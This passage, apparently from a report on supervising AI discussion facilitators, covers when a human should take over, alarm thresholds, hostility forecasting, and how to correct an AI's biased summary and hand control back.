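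The most serious harm comes when supervisors replace the group's judgement with their own. A supervisor who thinks the panel is heading for a foolish recommendation can easily convince themselves that the discussion has gone wrong and needs a human. Taking over at that point steers the group, and it is hard to challenge because the supervisor can always say they meant to protect the process. The danger is greatest early in a discussion, when the residents have said too little to show whether the idea is foolish or only unfamiliar.

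Unnecessary interventions may also reduce goodwill. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that calling on people directly can get them to participate now but make them less receptive later if it causes enough discomfort, though they did not test this. If they are right, taking over for a minor squabble may make people less likely to listen to the supervisor when something serious happens.

### Whether people tend to step in too early

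The evidence on human timing is mixed. Tsirmpas and colleagues asked people to judge where a facilitator should step in and found that most were cautious. They had to weigh preventing harmful speech against letting the conversation continue naturally. People sometimes disagreed because they were looking at different parts of the same exchange. In one case, some wanted to restrain the speakers because they saw signs that the argument was escalating, while others saw something worth encouraging.

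A more recent experiment suggests that people who have something to contribute often speak too soon. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people held 35 group chats by text about research questions or about planning trips and events. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as a price or a piece of evidence, and marked when each would have been welcome. Outsiders then read the chats one turn at a time and decided when to post each message without seeing what came next. In 39.7% of cases they posted before any participant would have wanted the message, and AI models did so somewhat more often.

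Participants were fairly flexible about timing. A typical participant would have accepted a message at any point within a stretch of six or seven turns, and for 77% of the messages there was at least one point that everyone accepted. But participants had the advantage of hindsight, while the outsiders did not know, for example, that the group would discuss hotels ten turns later.

The two results may differ because of what people had to decide. In the study by Tsirmpas and colleagues, people could conclude that nothing was needed. The outsiders started with a message and had to decide where in the conversation to post it, which may have made them hurry. A supervisor whose only job is to watch for trouble may feel a similar pressure to intervene. However, posting a hotel price too soon is a far smaller mistake than taking over a meeting.

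### Facilitators that intervene wrongly or not at all

*To Err is AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple chatbot designed to make mistakes. In the experiment, 175 online workers, in groups of three to six, had 25 minutes to write a tweet advertising a bake sale. The study predates facilitators built on current LLMs, but few others have compared wrong interventions with missed ones in live groups.

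The chatbot sent members private messages every eight minutes. In some groups it told every member that they were contributing less than others, which was usually false and so was like a false alarm. In other groups it told everyone that they were contributing enough, even though the researchers had planted an automated member that barely spoke, so the message was like a miss. A third set of groups received a neutral remark about the value of diverse opinions.

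| Measure | Wrongly told to contribute more | Wrongly told that all was well | Neutral remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to accept the chatbot (1 to 7) | 2.69 | 4.96 | 4.01 |
| Quality of the discussion experience (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 6.77 | 6.52 |
| Group participation, weighted by message quality | 110 | 80 | 76 |

People disliked the false criticism but worked harder after it. One said it "did light a fire under our butts", while another complained that it stressed people who were already performing. The extra effort did not significantly equalize participation or improve the tweets.

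In another version, the chatbot asked members whether its assessment was right, and apologised and corrected itself if they disagreed. Members it had wrongly criticised then rated the discussion 6.39, which was no longer clearly lower than the rating from members who had been told all was well. They still disliked the chatbot, rating it 2.81. A supervisor who takes over unnecessarily might therefore restore the mood by admitting the mistake, without becoming much better liked.

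The high ratings after missed problems should concern organisers. Members who were told that everyone was contributing tended to believe it, and one said they had "just assumed" the others were doing their share. Participants are likely to complain about unnecessary interventions, which they can see, but much less likely to complain when a necessary one never comes. If organisers adjust the timing only in response to complaints, supervisors will gradually learn to step in too late.

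The experiment exaggerates the advantage of missing a problem, because the chatbot told people they were doing well instead of staying silent. Compared with the neutral remark, which is a fairer baseline, false criticism still significantly worsened the discussion experience, by 0.36 points on the seven-point scale.

### An AI facilitator that spoke less

Newer evidence suggests that a facilitator can hold back without much loss. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) began with 144 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy question, negotiated how to divide some money and chose a charity, with an AI facilitator following instructions the researchers had written for each task. An LLM then used the transcripts and the participants' feedback to write 53 rules for a new facilitator, called GUIDE, which the researchers tried on 154 new groups with the same tasks.

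Many of the rules concern when to stay silent. GUIDE should not interrupt when messages arrive less than 20 seconds apart. After a controversial claim, it should wait 60 to 90 seconds so that people can think. If someone flatly rejects a proposal, GUIDE should give the other members a chance to persuade them before treating the discussion as deadlocked. But it should correct the group at once when they misunderstand the rules of the task.

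GUIDE spoke an average of 4.0 times per discussion, compared with 5.3 for the earlier facilitators, and used 29% fewer words. Participants reported less friction and anger (an average of 1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) and felt very slightly more comfortable speaking. Groups reached agreement about as often as before, and none of the differences in task results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

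GUIDE may sometimes have held back too much. Among groups that reached a deal in the negotiation, the number that left some of the money undivided rose from 3 out of 130 to 12 out of 138. This could be chance, because it was one of several comparisons, but an attentive facilitator would have caught such slips. Participants also rated GUIDE 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive. They were already more sceptical of AI facilitators than the earlier participants were, which explains only part of the gap.

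In both studies, some people who had looked forward to having an AI facilitator ended up dissatisfied. With the earlier facilitators, they tended to be in discussions where there was more friction and the AI spoke more than usual, whereas with GUIDE they tended to be in ones where it spoke less than usual. People may want an AI facilitator to hold back only up to a point, although some participants in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues also wanted the AI to interrupt less.

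These results come from comparing two studies, not from a randomised experiment. Different people took part at different times, and the rules changed what the AI said as well as how often it spoke. For example, the AI had to ask only one question at a time and match the group's style of language. Either rule could have reduced friction even if the AI had spoken just as often.

This evidence comes mostly from AI facilitators sending ill-timed or unnecessary messages, and none of it concerns a human taking over too early. A group can ignore a message, but a takeover lasts longer and changes who is in charge. Participants might forgive a person more easily than a chatbot, or they might find it more humiliating when a person decides they cannot manage on their own.

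### An experiment that would separate early from late

Researchers could measure the effects of timing by adding a delayed condition to the randomised test of takeovers suggested earlier. When the software or the supervisor first flagged a problem, the researchers would randomly assign the session to an immediate takeover, a takeover three minutes later if the problem persisted, or no takeover. The same trained supervisors would work in all three conditions. Threats and disclosures of abuse would have to be exempt, because nobody should delay help in those cases for an experiment.

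The researchers would need to count every session in the delayed condition, including those where the group solved the problem during the three minutes. If they looked only at sessions that still needed a takeover, they would select the harder cases, as in the Taobao comparison. They would also learn from the groups that recovered on their own how often an immediate takeover is unnecessary.

Suppose the main outcome is whether all the members of a group would be willing to work together again, and that they would be in 50% of groups after a late takeover and 65% after an early one. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 170 troubled sessions in each of the three conditions, or 510 in total. If one session in five runs into trouble, the researchers would have to run about 2,550 sessions.

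Researchers could use far fewer groups by staging the problem, as Do and colleagues did with their silent member. The AI could leave one person's objection out of a summary in every session, so that all 510 groups would count. To test premature takeovers, other groups could receive briefing sheets that make them disagree strongly but harmlessly, and a supervisor would take over in a random half of them. With 170 groups in each half, the whole experiment would need 850 groups, nearly three times as many as Liu and colleagues had in their two studies together. A staged problem is less realistic than a real quarrel, and the researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

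## Setting the conditions for a takeover

Nobody has run an experiment like this, so organisers have to rely on weaker evidence to decide when a supervisor should take over. They should write down the conditions before the session. During a quarrel, a supervisor has little time to weigh the consequences of taking over, and one who dislikes where a panel is heading can easily find a reason to step in. Setting the conditions in advance helps with both problems, and writing them down lets anyone check afterwards whether the supervisor kept to them.

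A useful condition includes a reason to act, an observable sign, and the mildest response likely to be enough. "Take over if things get heated" is too vague, since two supervisors would apply it differently. They would probably agree on when to apply "if a resident insults another resident twice in five minutes, pause the AI".

### Grounds and graded responses

Supervisors have four main responses. They can watch, giving one session their full attention and reading back over the last few minutes. They can correct a single message by blocking or rewriting it. They can pause the AI for a few minutes while the group carries on or takes a break. Or they can take over.

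| Ground | Observable sign | First response | When to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to a person | A threat, a disclosure of abuse or talk of self-harm | Take over | Immediately |
| A participant's request | Someone asks for a human | Answer in person, privately if possible | They do not want the AI to continue |
| False or biased summary | The summary contradicts the record or omits an objection | Correct the message | The AI repeats the error |
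| Signs of steering | The AI seeks approval for one proposal before the group has discussed others | Correct the message | The AI does it again before the same decision |
| A task beyond the AI | The group is stuck and the AI's attempt to help has failed | Watch | A second attempt fails too |
| Rising hostility | Remarks about people instead of proposals | Watch, then pause the AI if the remarks continue | The remarks resume after the pause, or their target stops speaking |
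| Technical failure | The AI goes silent, repeats itself or answers messages nobody sent | Pause the AI | It has not recovered within two minutes |

Nobody has tested this proposed list in live groups. The two minutes and the number of attempts are starting points to adjust after trial sessions.

The supervisor takes over immediately when there is danger, because a milder response could leave someone at risk. A request for a human often doesn't require a takeover. For example, a resident may only want to point out that the AI has misspelt her name, and the supervisor can deal with that without interrupting anyone else.

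When checking a summary, a supervisor should look first for missing objections. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten policy questions, and found that the LLMs' summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The same study suggests that using another LLM to check the summary works poorly. When LLMs and people rated the same summaries, the correlation between their ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on people's ratings reached only about 0.48. Newer LLMs may rate summaries better, but on a panel of six a supervisor can check whether the summary mentions everyone who objected.

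Supervisors can use the sign for steering to detect only the most obvious cases, because shifts like those Parisi and colleagues found show up only across many groups. A supervisor who corrects a message for steering should therefore also record it, so that the organiser can look for the same pattern in other groups.

It is harder to define a task beyond the AI. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, list eight ways in which a group's work can break down:

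- conflict between goals or preferences
- uncertainty about what the group has to decide
- a plan without essential details, such as who will do what
- a forgotten constraint, such as the budget
- drift away from the goal
- a loop, in which people repeat the same arguments
- participation that is dominated by one perspective
- a risky commitment, made before anyone has examined the dangers

Disagreement or delay counts as a breakdown only if it blocks the group. In a test on 3,244 moments from group conversations, LLMs responded more appropriately when they followed this scheme than when they simply wrote the next reply. The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because silence was the right response in half of the moments and an LLM judged the results.

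The AI should respond first to most of these breakdowns, and a human should take over if it tries to help and fails. A risky commitment is more urgent than the others because a group that is about to vote may not have time for the AI to try twice.

### Why the need for a human is hard to detect

Software can easily detect that the AI has gone silent. Detecting that a discussion needs help is much harder, partly because researchers define that need in the three ways described earlier. An alarm that predicts derailment perfectly can still miss a shy resident whom nobody has let speak. Organisers should therefore ask vendors which definition they used.

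In the main experiment by Tsirmpas and colleagues, ten experts and six LLMs read six-comment excerpts from real discussions. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would encourage something in the excerpt, discourage something, or leave it alone. The experts had trained in facilitation tactics for the study but were not practising facilitators.

Most of the experts would have left most of the discussions alone, whereas the LLMs chose to intervene much more often. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the answer that most of the LLMs gave. For these excerpts, the experts chose to do nothing 61% of the time, compared with 6% for the LLMs. Some of the excerpts contained little more than greetings and thanks, which the LLMs often chose to encourage.

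The LLMs also missed hostility. In an argument about childcare, one person directed a crude description of pregnancy at another, who called it a poor argument. All ten experts would have discouraged this. Three of the six LLMs would have encouraged something in the exchange instead, and a fourth would have done both. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that these models detected an exchange of arguments but not how hostile it was. An organiser could not fix such an alarm just by changing its sensitivity, because reducing false alarms would probably increase misses.

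Experts were most confident in their ratings when they would have done nothing. In a separate test, LLMs predicted whether the facilitator of a real discussion would speak next, and most were better at recognising when the facilitator would stay silent. Silence was also the more common outcome, as facilitators spoke next in roughly 25% to 36% of cases, depending on the type of discussion. The most reliable program was a small classifier trained on such discussions. When it predicted that the facilitator would speak, it was right 32% to 42% of the time, only slightly better than predicting an intervention every time.

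The six LLMs were open models released in 2024 and early 2025, well behind those of late 2026. Newer models still tend to speak too early. In the chat-timing experiment by Wang and colleagues, 15 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6, decided turn by turn when to post a useful message. They posted too early in 46.4% of cases, compared with 39.7% for people. However, the best model picked a participant's ideal moment for 32.8% of the messages, compared with 23.7% for people.

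Given the whole transcript, the models chose a moment that at least one participant found acceptable 92.7% of the time. But where Wang and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, 93% of the justifications for posting mentioned only that the message was relevant, and about one in 700 considered waiting for a better moment. Liu and colleagues found that explicit rules about silence can help. All of this evidence concerns when to send a message, so it applies to takeover alarms only by analogy.

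### How likely failure has to be

Supervisors will rarely be certain that a session is failing, so the conditions should also specify how likely failure has to be before they take over. Doctors face a similar decision, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. That probability depends on how much harm the disease and the treatment can do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely. They want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, because chemotherapy is so harmful.

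For a takeover, let p be the probability that the session will fail without a human. B is the harm that a takeover would avoid if the session is failing, and C is the cost of a needless takeover, such as lost time and annoyed participants. On average, taking over gains pB and costs (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a failed mediation would do nine times as much harm as a needless takeover. With B = 9 and C = 1, the supervisor should take over if the probability of failure is above 10%. In a workplace meeting where failure would do only twice as much harm as a needless takeover, B = 2 and the threshold is 33%. If a person's safety is at stake and B = 999, the threshold is 0.1%, which is why the supervisor takes over immediately when someone is in danger.

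Organisers can set the threshold without measuring B and C separately by asking how many needless takeovers they would accept to rescue one failing session. If the answer is nine, the threshold is 10%, and if it is two, 33%. A threshold set this way is easier to justify than a cut-off taken from a rating scale, like the one tested by Córdova and colleagues, whose AI facilitator speaks when a score exceeds 70.

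B also depends on the supervisor's skill. If the supervisor could rescue only half of the failing mediations, B would fall from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold would rise to 18%. If the supervisor is no better than the AI at calming people, B is zero for an ordinary quarrel, and the supervisor should not take over because of one.

### Why most alarms may be false

If few sessions fail, most alarms will be false, even if the alarm detects 80% of failing sessions, so an alarm alone may not be enough to justify a takeover. Suppose 5 of every 100 sessions are failing, and the alarm goes off in 80% of these and in 10% of the healthy ones. It will flag 4 failing sessions and an average of 9.5 healthy ones, so only about 30% of its alarms will be real.

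This is above the mediation's threshold of 10%, so the supervisor should take over. It is just below the meeting's threshold of 33%, so the alarm justifies only a closer look there. If failure were more common, with 20 of every 100 sessions failing, 16 of the alarm's 24 warnings would be correct, and that would justify a takeover in the meeting too.

Organisers should use trial sessions to estimate how often sessions fail, and ask vendors for the rate of false alarms per session instead of per check. An alarm that checks a healthy discussion every minute, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 26% chance of going off at least once in half an hour if the checks are independent. The true figure will probably be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same conversation.

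### Forecasting when a conversation will turn hostile

Researchers have worked on forecasting hostility for years, mostly in online forums. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) compared 13 models on discussions from Change My View, a section of Reddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A conversation counted as hostile if it ended with a comment that a moderator had removed for rudeness. The models received one comment at a time and had to flag a hostile conversation before the rude comment appeared.

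The most accurate model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, raised an alert in 76% of the conversations that turned hostile, on average about four comments before the attack. It also raised an alert in 34% of the conversations that stayed civil. In the benchmark, 69% of its alerts were correct, but the researchers had chosen the conversations so that half turned hostile. If 5% of an organiser's sessions turned hostile, about 10% of the alerts would be correct. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and a newer or larger model might do better.

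In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) asked nine volunteers to do the same task as a game. After each comment, a volunteer either raised an alert or revealed the next comment. By their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate overall as Gemma 2. They raised alerts in only 16% of the civil conversations but missed more of the hostile ones than Gemma 2 did.

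Gemma 2's estimate of the risk averaged 61% when the volunteers raised alerts and 72% when the model did, so the volunteers' advantage did not come from waiting for stronger signs of tension. They were better at anticipating when people would calm down. Estimated tension fell immediately after 24% of the volunteers' alerts, compared with 61% of the model's.

To imitate this, Kim and colleagues added a step before each alert. When Gemma 2 classified a moment as tense, an LLM wrote ten possible next replies. If at least eight would have brought the estimated risk back below the alert level, the system waited for the next real comment instead of sending an alert. This reduced false alarms from 34% to 27%, but also reduced the share of hostile conversations caught from 76% to 68%.

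Whether that is an improvement depends on the stakes. The last two columns below show the results of applying the takeover rule to 100 sessions, 5 of which turn hostile, assuming the supervisor takes over after every alert. The gain is the harm avoided minus the loss from needless takeovers, with C = 1.

| Forecaster | Hostile conversations caught | False alarms | Correct alerts if 5% turn hostile | Gain if B = 9 | Gain if B = 99 |
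|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 76% | 34% | 10% | 2 | 344 |
| Gemma 2 with the waiting step | 68% | 27% | 12% | 5 | 313 |
| Volunteers, second round | 56% | 16% | 16% | 10 | 260 |

The volunteers raise the alarm less readily than the model. They do best when failure is moderately harmful, and the model does best when failure would be disastrous. An organiser might therefore set a higher alarm threshold for quarrels than for threats. The volunteers' figures are rough because they judged only 84 different conversations.

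Forecasters may also perform worse on an organiser's own discussions than on a benchmark. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) write in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* that existing methods often struggle with new kinds of conversation and when there are few examples to learn from. A council running residents' panels would face both problems. Yuan and colleagues improved forecasts by training their model on both the wording of remarks and their speech acts, meaning what each remark does, such as asking a question or making a request.

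Supervisors can look for some of the same signs themselves. Korre and colleagues report that personal attacks often follow a burst of "you" and "your", or replies that suddenly go off topic. In the conversations Kim and colleagues studied, phrases such as "people like you" and "you sound like" were typical of the replies after alerts that the system raised without delay. When the system delayed an alert, people more often softened a claim with "I would argue" or discussed what a word meant. A resident who says "I don't think we mean the same thing by late opening" may be ending the quarrel without help.

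An alert should also include the reason it was triggered. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), a study of software developers' discussions on GitHub, used an LLM to summarise how a conversation was developing and then to forecast from the summary whether it would turn hostile. A supervisor called in from another session could read a summary like this much faster than the transcript.

### When to wait for more information

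A supervisor who waits for another comment, as the volunteers did, learns more about whether the session is really failing, but waiting also shrinks B because a later takeover repairs less damage. Doctors face the same problem when they can order a test before deciding on treatment. Pauker and Kassirer therefore used two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how both thresholds follow from the basic one and the accuracy of the test.

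After an alarm, a supervisor can read the last few minutes of the session before deciding whether to take over. Suppose the probability of failure after an alarm is 30%, and that supervisors correctly recognise 90% of failing sessions but misjudge 20% of healthy ones as failing. If the session looks bad, the probability of failure rises to about 65%, and if it looks fine, it drops to about 5%. In both the mediation and the meeting, the supervisor should then take over only if the session looks bad.

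The table gives the average gain from each choice after an alarm, again with C = 1.

| Session | Take over at once | Look first, losing no time | Look first, losing a third of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation (B = 9) | 1.96 | 2.26 | 1.46 |
| Meeting (B = 2) | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

If looking took no time, the supervisor should look first in both cases. If the delay uses up a third of the benefit (B), the supervisor should take over the mediation immediately but still look first in the meeting. In the mediation, looking first is worthwhile only if it uses up less than about an eighth of B, so if B shrinks by 10% of its original value every minute, a one-minute look is worthwhile but a two-minute look is not. In the meeting, looking first is better than doing nothing even if it uses up almost three-quarters of B.

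Nobody knows how fast B shrinks in a real group, and even the Taobao experiment could not establish how much of the harm in its late takeovers came from the delay. Organisers will have to guess how much B will shrink before a takeover, and should include the time an alarm waits for a busy supervisor. If a quarrel is getting worse because of the AI, they can slow the loss by pausing the AI and suggesting a short break, which gives the supervisor time to read.

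For hostility on a library panel, the council might write this condition. If the software raises an alert or a resident makes a personal remark, the supervisor opens the session and reads the last three minutes. If the remarks have stopped, the supervisor watches for two more minutes and then leaves. If they continue, the supervisor pauses the AI and suggests a five-minute break. The supervisor takes over if the remarks resume after the break or if their target stops speaking. If anyone makes a threat, the supervisor takes over immediately.

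## Carrying out a takeover and handing control back

A supervisor who decides to take over has to silence the AI, find out what is going on and explain the change to the group, often while people are still talking. Nobody has tested a procedure for taking over from an AI facilitator. The one below draws on research on drivers who take back control from automated cars, on customer service, and on how people react when AIs and robots make mistakes.

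### The steps in order

1. Stop the AI's pending messages, including private ones and timed announcements.
2. Learn the state of the conversation.
3. Tell participants who is now facilitating, and why.
4. Correct any wrong summary, and anything the group has built on it.
5. Deal with the cause, in the group and in the AI.
6. Decide whether to hand back, and on what terms.
7. Record what happened.

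The first step in a takeover is to stop the AI. A facilitator like the one Córdova and colleagues built keeps drafting new messages, so a supervisor who just started talking could be competing with it. If the AI also writes to members privately, silencing it only in the group chat would leave those conversations running. Organisers need one control that stops the AI in every chat, and should test it before the session.

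The order of these steps can change slightly. During a quarrel, the supervisor can say who they are straight away and ask for a minute to read. If someone is in danger, helping that person comes before everything except stopping the AI.

### What the supervisor must know in the first minute

Some self-driving cars signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these transitions. They define takeover time as the time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers took far longer than average, so Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average driver.

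Drivers who have taken back control of a car still need extra time to notice everything that matters, according to *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021). Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed settled within eight to ten seconds, while signs of stress such as a raised heart rate lasted longer. They also cite a study in which about a quarter of drivers kept straying out of their lane for more than five minutes.

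The specific times for drivers don't apply to conversation, but supervisors probably also gain control before they understand the situation. A supervisor can silence the AI with one click and still not know whose objection it ignored. Unlike a driver on a motorway, who covers about 30 metres every second, the supervisor can usually pause, for example by giving a residents' panel a two-minute break. The supervisor can also ask the participants what happened.

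In one minute, a supervisor reading at an assumed 240 words a minute would get through less than four minutes of a typical charity discussion with Parisi and colleagues' AI summariser. Hiding the AI's long messages would raise this to more than nine minutes. If the discussion were spoken at 150 words a minute, the supervisor would get through only 1.6 minutes of the transcript.

The supervisor therefore has to look for particular things:

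- what set off the takeover, ideally the exact message
- whether anyone is at risk or has asked for help
- what the group is deciding, and whether a vote is close
- what the people involved said in their own words
- what participants told the AI in confidence, so as not to reveal it

A good alert gives the human facilitator some of the information needed to take over. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites driving studies in which people took over faster when the alert indicated what to do, and understood the situation better when it included more information about the hazard. In a discussion, the alert could link to the disputed message and suggest checking the last summary. The suggestion is riskier than the link, because software that has misread the discussion may recommend the wrong action.

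### Why the AI should not brief the supervisor alone

Designers of customer service systems usually want the AI to brief the human. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends an easy-to-read summary of the conversation and everything the AI has tried, so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. It also recommends telling customers that a handover is happening and why. This advice is sensible when a chatbot has understood a request but cannot carry it out.

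Relying on the AI's handover summary is risky when the AI's misunderstanding caused the takeover. The same model writes the summary from the same conversation, which probably includes its own earlier wrong summary, so it may well repeat the error. A supervisor who relies on it will then announce the error again with a human's authority.

Asking a different LLM for the summary only partly solves this. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found a bias against minority views whichever model wrote the summary, so a second model may leave out the same people as the first.

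A safer briefing would list what ordinary software can count, such as the time left and how often each person has spoken, and show the original messages on the disputed point. The AI's summary can appear beside them, marked as unchecked. The supervisor can then explain their own understanding to the person concerned and ask if it is right. This takes a few seconds and saves that person from explaining everything again.

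### When the AI misstates a minority's position

Suppose six residents on the library panel are discussing Sunday closing. Four support it, but Amina and Tom would accept it only if the library stayed open late on Thursdays. In its summary, the AI says that everyone supports Sunday closing and that Amina and Tom would also like later hours on Thursdays, presenting their condition as a preference. Amina objects that she hasn't agreed to that.

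The supervisor, Ruth, could change the summary silently, correct it openly or take over. Nobody has compared these responses in a live group, so the table gives only their likely effects.

| Response | What the group sees | What residents may conclude | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | The summary changes without explanation | The AI was right, or corrected itself | Amina seems to have complained about nothing |
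| Announced correction | A named person admits the error and restates the position | Objections get results, and the AI needs checking | A short interruption |
| Full takeover | A person replaces the AI and leads the discussion | Something serious has gone wrong | Amina seems to have stopped the meeting, and Ruth has more chances to steer |

A silent correction is fine if nobody has seen the summary yet, but it is the worst choice once someone has. People who read the first version may go on believing it, and those who read only the corrected one won't know why Amina is annoyed. The group also never learns that the AI made a mistake, so people may trust its next summary more than they should.

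For a first error, Ruth should correct the summary openly and let the AI continue. She could write: "I'm Ruth, the supervisor. The AI's summary was wrong. Amina and Tom accept Sunday closing only if the library opens late on Thursdays." She should then ask them both whether her correction is accurate.

Five minutes later, the AI drafts a recommendation with the same mistake. Under the conditions set out earlier, a repeated error calls for a takeover. Ruth stops the AI and rereads what Amina and Tom wrote, ignoring the AI's notes. She tells the group that she will lead for now because the AI has got the same point wrong twice, and she apologises to Amina and Tom.

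Correcting the sentence is not enough, because the other four may have supported Sunday closing thinking it came without conditions. Ruth asks whether they still support it with the Thursday condition. If the group has already planned how to spend the savings, she reopens that too, since late opening would use up some of the money. She shouldn't argue for Amina and Tom's position, though, and the group may reject the condition once it understands it.

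Ruth also has to fix the cause. The wrong summary is probably still in the text the AI reads before writing, so she replaces it with wording that Amina and Tom approve. She adds an instruction to report conditions as conditions, then has the AI draft the next summary where only she can see it.

### Whether an explained handover restores trust

Researchers do not seem to have tested this in a facilitated group. In the closest experiments, people interacted one-on-one with a chatbot or a robot.

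Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, asked people to question a scripted chatbot about a rice cooker. The chatbot made either two or six errors, such as giving the capacity as 16 litres instead of 1.6. Half of the participants then saw a message, presented as coming from a human employee, with an apology, corrections and advice to check the details at checkout. In the first of two studies, 236 participants rated the chatbot's service from 1 to 7.

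| Chatbot's errors | No human | Human message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.48 | 5.77 |
| Six | 2.73 | 3.87 |

The human message made up for less than half of the loss caused by the extra errors. In the second study, with 364 participants, it weakened the link between errors and frustration. It did not clearly reduce participants' discomfort at discovering that a source they had relied on was wrong.

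The experiment can't show whether the human or the correction helped, because participants who saw no human never received a correction. Chen and colleagues also measured service quality, not trust, and asked only about the chatbot. The chatbot's rating rose after the human message even though it had made the same errors, so participants seem to have given it some credit for the human's work. If something similar happened in a group, a good intervention by Ruth could make the AI look more reliable than it is. We don't know whether her explanation would increase trust in her or in the whole process.

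Some evidence favors having the supervisor deliver the correction personally. *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* reports an experiment with simulated failures in which human agents softened people's negative evaluations, while a chatbot made them worse.

Ruth's explanation should also be specific. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier research on robots, which found that combining an explanation with an apology is among the best ways to repair trust, and that a detailed explanation works better than a general admission. However, a review cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025) found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations.

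What an apology should say also depends on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) had 162 online workers compare apologies from a chatbot. They generally preferred one that explained the mistake, but after a biased answer they favoured one that acknowledged its emotional impact. Reporting the majority's view as everyone's is close to bias, so Ruth should explain the error and acknowledge that being misrepresented is frustrating. However, the workers were judging which apology they liked, and their preferred apology may not have increased their trust in the chatbot.

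Studies disagree about whether accepting blame repairs trust better than placing it elsewhere. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that robots which apologise and accept blame can do better than those which deny it. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. A supervisor should give the true cause even if a false excuse would work better, because trust restored by a false excuse is unwarranted.

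### Whether trust in the AI recovers after handback

The best available evidence comes from a chatbot that failed and then succeeded without human help. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024), 257 people used a chatbot for three banking or insurance tasks. Depending on the participant, the chatbot failed to understand the first task, the second, the third or none. When it failed on the first task, people's trust in it averaged about 1 out of 7 for that task and about 6 for the next, which it handled properly.

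Overall trust, measured at the end, recovered less. It averaged about 5.2 among people who saw no failure, 4.3 among those who saw the first task fail, 3.9 among those who saw the second fail and 3.5 among those who saw the third fail. The stakes of the task made no clear difference.

Trust rebounded on a new task, not on the one that had failed. By analogy, an AI that returns to run the speaking queue may quickly regain the residents' trust as a timekeeper, while Amina, quite reasonably, still doubts its summaries.

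Late errors also reduced trust the most in an experiment by Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), reported in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. The 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images, with at most one error, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Average trust fell to 2.72 after a serious error on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor one. The pairwise differences were significant only when participants were playing military operators, not social media moderators. After an early error, some people changed their minds as the AI classified the remaining images correctly.

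Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging for an AI to perform well at the end. An organiser could do the same by handing control back to the AI for the last five minutes so that it closes the session smoothly. Participants might then trust the AI more without having better reason to.

### Deciding whether to hand back

The decision to hand control back should depend on whether the AI is likely to do its job well for the rest of the session. One correct draft is weak evidence of that. An AI that misstates one summary in five will pass a single check 80% of the time, and three independent checks in a row 51% of the time. Ruth could therefore hand back only part of the work, letting the AI run the timer and the speaking queue while she approves every summary before the group sees it.

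She should keep running the session herself if she cannot find the cause, if a vote is only minutes away, or if the people the AI misrepresented don't want it to resume. She should ask Amina and Tom privately, because they may not want to hold up the meeting a second time.

A second takeover for the same fault is a good reason not to hand control back to the AI again that day. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as a robot's errors accumulate, and that breaking a promise damages trust more than failing after a simpler attempt to repair it. Ruth therefore shouldn't promise that the AI will get it right from now on, but she can promise to read each summary first, because she controls that.

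The end of an agenda item is a natural time to hand control back to the AI, since the group then avoids changing facilitators in the middle of an argument. Gruden and colleagues point out that the time drivers need to settle affects how soon control should change hands again, and a supervisor who has just handled a quarrel may also need a few minutes to settle. Before restarting the AI, Ruth tells the group what the AI will do, what she will keep doing herself and how to call her back.

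She then writes the record while she still remembers the details. It should include the times of the takeover and handback, the AI's wrong summary and the corrected one, the reason she gave the group, any decision the group reopened, and any change she made to the AI's instructions. If other panels are using the same software, she should immediately send their supervisors a copy of the AI's wrong summary, because the AI may be reporting conditions as wishes there too.

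## Telling participants about the oversight, and how it changes their trust

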